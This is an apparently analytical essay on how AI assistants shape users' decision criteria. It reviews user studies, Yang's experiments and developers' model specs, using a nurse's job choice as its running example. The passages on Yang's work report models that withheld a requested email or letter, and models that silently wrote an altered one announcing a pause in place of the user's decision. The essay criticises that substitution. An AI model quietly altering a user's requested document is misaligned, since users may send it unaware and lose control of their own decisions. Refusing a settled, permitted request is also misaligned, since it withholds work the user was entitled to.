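In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried the approach on a harder task. They built two investment assistants on GPT-4o. RecommendAI told users which funds to buy or sell. ExtendAI asked users to write down their own plan and reasons, then added comments to what they wrote, mostly without naming funds to buy. Each of the 21 participants used both assistants to revise a portfolio for an imaginary cautious investor aged 40. Most participants had invested in such funds before.

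| | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Funds examined, out of 31 | 19.7 | 12.9 |
| Countries added to the portfolio | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Felt confident in their decisions | 67% | 86% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the results | 67% | 43% |
| Said the assistant gave them new insights | 52% | 67% |

Participants looked at more funds with ExtendAI and spread their money slightly better across countries, though they spread it slightly better across industries with RecommendAI. With so few people and no statistical tests, chance could explain any of these differences. The drop from 86% confident to 43% satisfied is more striking. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that people may have relied on RecommendAI too much, or felt less responsible for decisions it had suggested and blamed it when they turned out badly.

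ExtendAI asked participants to write their plans first, which took them 8.4 minutes, about as long as they spent on the whole task with RecommendAI. Some found the writing annoying, and some had trouble putting their strategy into words. Overall, 11 participants preferred RecommendAI and 10 preferred ExtendAI.

A user's own standard can also be poor. The imaginary investor wanted a diversified portfolio for about ten years, but some participants tried to profit from the latest market news. They dismissed ExtendAI's comments on diversification as too general and ignored RecommendAI when it contradicted the news. ExtendAI more often made people feel it had confirmed their plan. One participant admitted to "looking for sentences confirming my strategy". An assistant that only builds on a user's reasons can leave a bad standard in place and make the user surer of it. If the nurse's plan is based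 on a mistake about her pension, the assistant should tell her, whatever she asked.

*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), which discusses the same experiment, recommends offering support when users have a rough idea of what to do but are still weighing the pros and cons. Users who have already settled on a plan find it hard to accommodate a suggestion that conflicts with it. For the nurse, a good moment would be after she has said what she wants from a job and before she decides about the clinic.

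### Showing what a recommendation rests on

Once the nurse has given her criteria, the assistant may still have a useful one to add. It could say, "You didn't mention promotion. Should it count?" This wording shows her that the criterion came from the assistant and lets her reject it. Users may not notice such additions on their own, as the trip planners in the CoTrace study discovered.

The assistant should also separate what it knows from how much each thing matters. The offer letter gives the salary, and the rota shows late shifts. The clinic's promotion prospects are a guess. Suppose the two jobs get these marks out of ten:

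| | Pay | Free evenings | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Clinic | 8 | 5 | 8 |

If the nurse gives evenings a weight of 0.6 and pay 0.4, the hospital wins by 6.8 to 6.2. Now let promotion have a weight of *p*, with evenings and pay sharing the rest in the same proportion as before. The clinic's lead is then:

clinic − hospital = 4*p* − 0.6(1 − *p*) = 4.6*p* − 0.6

The clinic scores higher once *p* is above about 0.13. With a weight of 0.2 on promotion, for example, it scores 6.6 to the alternative's 6.2. The weak reply's recommendation could therefore depend entirely on a criterion the nurse had not mentioned.

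The assistant doesn't need to show her the algebra. It could say, "On what you've told me, I'd stay. If promotion matters to you even a little, the clinic comes out slightly ahead." She then knows to think about how much weight to give promotion, which only she can decide. She can settle the clinic's mark for promotion by asking how many nurses it has promoted. If that mark turned out to be 5 instead of 8, promotion would need a weight above 0.375 to change the result.

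The threshold needs the same treatment. "The clinic is better" implies that any improvement is reason enough to move. The nurse may want a larger improvement, since she would have to leave colleagues she likes and learn a new system. If she requires a lead of one full point, the clinic qualifies only if promotion has a weight of at least about 0.35. The assistant can state the threshold it is using and check it with her: "I'm assuming you'd move for a small improvement. Would you?"

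Researchers have tested questioning and delays much more than this kind of disclosure. The closest evidence is from Gajos and Mamykina's experiments on judging meals, where people learned from an AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation. This is a reason to show the nurse the comparison before the verdict, or to give the verdict only if she wants it. General warnings that an AI can be wrong have had mixed results, and she wouldn't learn from them that promotion is the criterion to question.

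A reply that discloses every assumption soon becomes too long to read, so the assistant can leave out any criterion, weight or threshold that couldn't plausibly change the recommendation. If the clinic paid more, promoted faster and had no late shifts, the nurse would gain little from hearing how changing her weights would affect the result.

### Keeping a standard that can change

At the end of the conversation, the nurse could write down the standard she arrived at: evenings matter most, then pay; promotion counts a little; weekends are ruled out; and she moves only for a clear improvement. She could apply this to another offer in the spring without asking anyone. If she later chose differently, she could see what had changed and decide whether she approved.

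An assistant that remembers a user's standard can save her from explaining it again, but it may also hold her to a standard she has abandoned. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, tested six models for this. Each model spent ten rounds discussing with a simulated executive whether removing a senior employee had been right. The executive then reversed position without giving a reason and asked for a document to carry out the new decision, such as an offer to reinstate the employee.

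The models supplied the document in 197 of 270 cases. GPT-5.5 did so in all 45 of its cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only four of 45, and in most of the others it asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. The earlier conversation made the difference, because when Yang made the same requests without it, the five models tested complied all 130 times.

In another scenario, a founder decided during the conversation not to take the company public and asked for an email telling the board. The model wrote that email in only nine of 90 replies. It withheld the email in 45, and in the other 36 it wrote one announcing a pause or delay instead.

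Asking an executive to explain a sudden reversal can be good advice, and a careful human assistant might do it too. Changing the decision in the email is much harder to defend, because the user may send the email without noticing the change.

Yang then tested what people do in such cases. In a role-play, 360 US adults invested in a startup and used an assistant, whose replies Yang had scripted, to write a letter supporting it. As the role-play required, they then withdrew and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The table shows four of the six ways the assistant responded.

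| Assistant's response | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88.3% | – | 11.7% |
| Asked whether they wanted its view first | 60.7% | – | 39.3% |
| Openly resisted, citing their earlier reasons | 59.6% | – | 40.4% |
| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% |

People who received the altered letter were no more likely to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision than people who received the letter they had asked for. Of the 45 who sent the altered letter, 11 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel.

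The other 34 said they now wanted only to suspend the investment, but the letter may not have changed their minds. Even when the assistant wrote the cancellation as asked, 43.3% of people ended up preferring suspension. The withdrawal was assigned to them as part of a role-play, so many were probably never committed to it. The experiment gives better evidence that people send altered letters than that such letters change what people want.

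The results also show that asking permission has a drawback. Yang concludes that assistants should pause to ask only when the stakes justify it. But the people the assistant asked had to take an extra step before they saw any letter, and some of those who stopped may have had good reasons to reconsider. The assistant could instead write the letter as requested and mention its concern alongside it, though Yang did not test that option.

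If the nurse accepts a job with late shifts in the spring, the assistant should write the acceptance and can remind her what she said about evenings. The case would be different if she had asked it to hold her to that rule. Yang describes a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and he was delighted. Users who want this kind of help could say when the rule ends or how they will cancel it.

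### Slowing the user down

Some designs go further than asking a question and put an obstacle into every exchange. Chen and Gero (2026) compared six of these designs in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*. Each of their 24 participants wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power, one with each design, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with no AI. Participants rated how strongly they felt that each paragraph was their own.

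| Condition | What was different | Ownership (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | – | 2.0 |
| Hold Reveal | Reply visible only while the user holds down four keys | 3.0 |
| User Echo | User drafts an answer before the model replies | 3.0 |
| Timer Lockout | Reply visible for 15 seconds at a time | 3.2 |
| Less is More | Replies of one sentence | 3.4 |
| Think Multiplier | Prompts of at least 20 words, with replies about half as long | 3.9 |
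| Elenchus | Model only asks questions | 4.3 |
| No AI | – | 4.7 |

Holding down four keys takes no thought about the topic, yet it raised people's sense of ownership about as much as drafting an answer first. Ownership ratings may therefore partly reflect how little of the model's text people could use. They don't measure whose criteria shaped the argument. Someone could feel that a paragraph was entirely theirs even if the model's questions had determined which considerations went into it.

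Participants later tried to recall what they had written. Their recall scores, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), averaged 0.38 for the ordinary chatbot, 0.78 for Elenchus and 0.88 for the paragraph they wrote alone. User Echo, the design closest to asking the nurse for her own view first, did not reliably improve recall, but it caused the smallest rise in frustration. Participants also often named it when asked which design had made the writing feel like theirs.

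The task took longer with each of the six designs than with the ordinary chatbot or with no AI. It took 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot, about three minutes longer with Elenchus, and about three and a half minutes longer with Think Multiplier. For a paragraph this short, people who want the work to be their own might do better to write without AI.

Some participants worked around the obstacles, including one who met the 20-word minimum by adding long strings of repeated letters. Others were frustrated because the help didn't fit their needs. One already knew what to argue and wanted supporting information from Elenchus, but got more questions. If a nurse has thought about an offer for three weeks and asks how much notice she has to give, the assistant should tell her the notice period rather than ask about her values.

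### Questions that steer

An assistant that only asks questions still chooses what to ask about. If it asks the nurse about her children, she will think about evenings, and if it asks where she wants to be in five years, she will think about promotion. The "thinking partner" assistants that recommended nothing still shifted people's value priorities, at least for a while.

*Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent given a general instruction to be neutral can still push people in one direction. The researchers recruited 128 people facing a major decision, such as whether to change jobs or have a child. Participants first wrote down their thoughts alone, then answered at least ten questions from one of two agents, both built on the same small language model. The researchers told the baseline agent to help people integrate "head, heart, and gut",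 keep its questions neutral and introduce no new viewpoints.

The other agent, Reflecti-Mate, also kept a tally. It sorted each person's thoughts into internal ones, such as feelings and values, external ones, such as facts and constraints, and ones based on experience. For each category, it calculated:

attention = number of thoughts + number of elaborations

Suppose the nurse has written three thoughts about pay and shifts, with two supporting details, and has said once, without explaining why, that the clinic makes her uneasy. External thoughts score 5, internal thoughts 1 and experience 0. Reflecti-Mate might ask her about an earlier job change or about why she feels uneasy.

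The researchers counted words associated with analysis, emotion and intuition. People who talked to the baseline agent used mostly analytical language, whatever style they had started with. Those who talked to Reflecti-Mate used less analytical language (by about half a standard deviation) and somewhat more emotional and intuitive language than the baseline group. They were also more likely to say the questions had helped them integrate head, heart and gut (72% against 44%), but no more likely to say the questions had helped them elaborate.

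Part of this difference comes from the wording of the questions. Reflecti-Mate's prepared questions asked about gut feelings and what "your heart" wants, which prompts emotional words and probably also agreement with a survey item about heart and gut. Tarvirdians and colleagues also argue that Reflecti-Mate preserved people's own style of reasoning, but people who began with very emotional or intuitive language used much less of it afterwards with either agent. Some of that fall would happen anyway, since extreme first scores tend to be followed by scores closer to the average.

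Both agents therefore steered users, the baseline towards analysis and Reflecti-Mate towards balance, which is also a standard. Someone who decides about a mortgage by arithmetic alone may have left their feelings out on purpose. Tarvirdians and colleagues say that Reflecti-Mate should respect such a choice, but the user has to tell it that the choice was deliberate.

A follow-up, *Why This and Not That?* (2026), has the agent show the user the pattern it has found in their thoughts when it would normally change the subject. The user says what they make of the pattern and chooses what to explore next, without being told which direction the agent would have taken. This gives users more control over the conversation, although they still choose from the agent's categories.

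Ten of the 128 participants complained that the agent wouldn't give advice or said they had expected some. Tarvirdians and colleagues suggest letting users switch between questions and direct advice. The nurse might answer two questions and then say, "Just tell me what you'd do." A direct reply can still state her criteria: "Stay, because you put evenings first. I'd change my answer if promotion mattered to you." Refusing to answer would protect her independence only if she then thought the decision through herself, and she could easily ask another assistant instead.

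### Help that lasts

These techniques can have three separate effects: a better decision now, more thought while making it, and a standard the user still applies later. Reicherts and colleagues measured the quality of decisions, Tarvirdians and colleagues measured people's language, and Chen and Gero measured memory and ownership. None of them gave participants a new decision weeks later to see which criteria the participants used.

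Reports that show users how they have used AI have the same gap. After seeing an analysis of their own conversations, some people in the oracle and CoTrace studies became unhappy with how much they used AI or determined to write more specific prompts, but neither study checked whether their later conversations changed.

In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether help carried over to new problems, but with simulated students. A small language model played a student working through 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers, and four larger models played teachers. A teacher saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could step in once with a message.

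The teachers stepped in 90% of the time, on average before the student was a fifth of the way through the reasoning. GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone. The teachers' messages turned a wrong answer into a right one in 25.5% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 5.4%. But on new problems that needed the same skill, students with a record of the earlier help did not reliably do better than students without one. Accuracy changed by −2 points in mathematics, −4 in debugging and +4 in brain teasers.

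This is weak evidence about how people learn, because the simulated student's only memory of the earlier problem was text in its prompt. The teachers' behaviour is more informative, because the researchers also had people teach the same student using 30 of the brain teasers.

| | Human teachers | Model teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in | 74% | 94% |
| Share of the reasoning seen first | 74% | 24% |
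| Messages that revealed the full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Messages that nearly gave the solution away | 29.7% | 45.1% |

The models helped early partly because of uncertainty. When Teo and colleagues showed them the student's complete reasoning and whether the answer was right, the models stepped in on fewer than 3% of the problems the student had solved. An assistant answering the nurse's first message is in the same position as a teacher who has read 50 characters of the student's reasoning, because it can't yet tell whether the nurse has a good standard of her own.

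The right amount of help also depends on what the user wants to keep. A student needs to learn the method, while someone fixing a printer may only want it to work. The nurse will probably get other job offers, so she has more reason to work out what she wants from a job than to learn how to read a clinic's rota.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers have written some of these aims into their public rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) reorganised the company's guidelines around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The update also adds guidance on how models should use memories and earlier conversations to understand what people want.

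Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model undermines a person's agency when it privately decides what they "really" want. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and it can raise these points, for instance by suggesting that the user will regret sending an angry email. But it should not act on a guess about what the user will choose later as if the user had already chosen it, as happened with the altered emails and letters in Yang's experiments.

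Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, has similar aims. It asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview and to support independent thinking. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, so Claude need not teach programming to someone who asks for a piece of code. Mowshowitz sees a difference in method, with OpenAI's document consisting mainly of rules for action and Anthropic's emphasising character and virtue.

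Whether the user would endorse the result on reflection is a sensible test for code but a weaker one for criteria, because an assistant that has changed the nurse's criteria has also changed what she will endorse. OpenAI's passage about the angry email has the same problem, since a model that helps someone reflect also chooses which overlooked consequences to mention. Neither rule replaces the simpler step of telling the user which considerations came from the assistant.

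These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and current models don't always comply. OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated guidelines and that it is exploring new ways to train them, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals.

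Yang's scenarios can test these aims, although the models came out before OpenAI's update. When the founder decided to keep the company private, GPT-5.4 wrote an email announcing something else in 13 of 15 runs and withheld the email in the other two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withheld it in all 15. Neither model carried out the decision in any run, but a user would have noticed Claude's refusal immediately and might have missed GPT-5.4's substitution. Teo and colleagues' benchmark tests a different aim, whether a model leaves people room to think. Neither test measures whether a model labels the criteria it adds or whether users keep their own.

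Both companies are especially careful about contested values. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude by default to give balanced information on such questions and not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. In an earlier version of its guidelines, OpenAI told models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". OpenAI also says that training models to obey or refuse instructions based on its own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

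Avoiding political opinions limits only a small part of the influence an assistant can have on people's values. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations and found that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. People ask Claude what to do in their own lives far more often. A rule against taking sides in an election doesn't help an assistant decide how much weight to give a nurse's evenings when it advises her about a clinic. A balanced answer may also misrepresent her priorities. If the assistant gave pay, evenings and promotion equal weight, the clinic would win by 7.0 to 5.7, although she had said that evenings came first.
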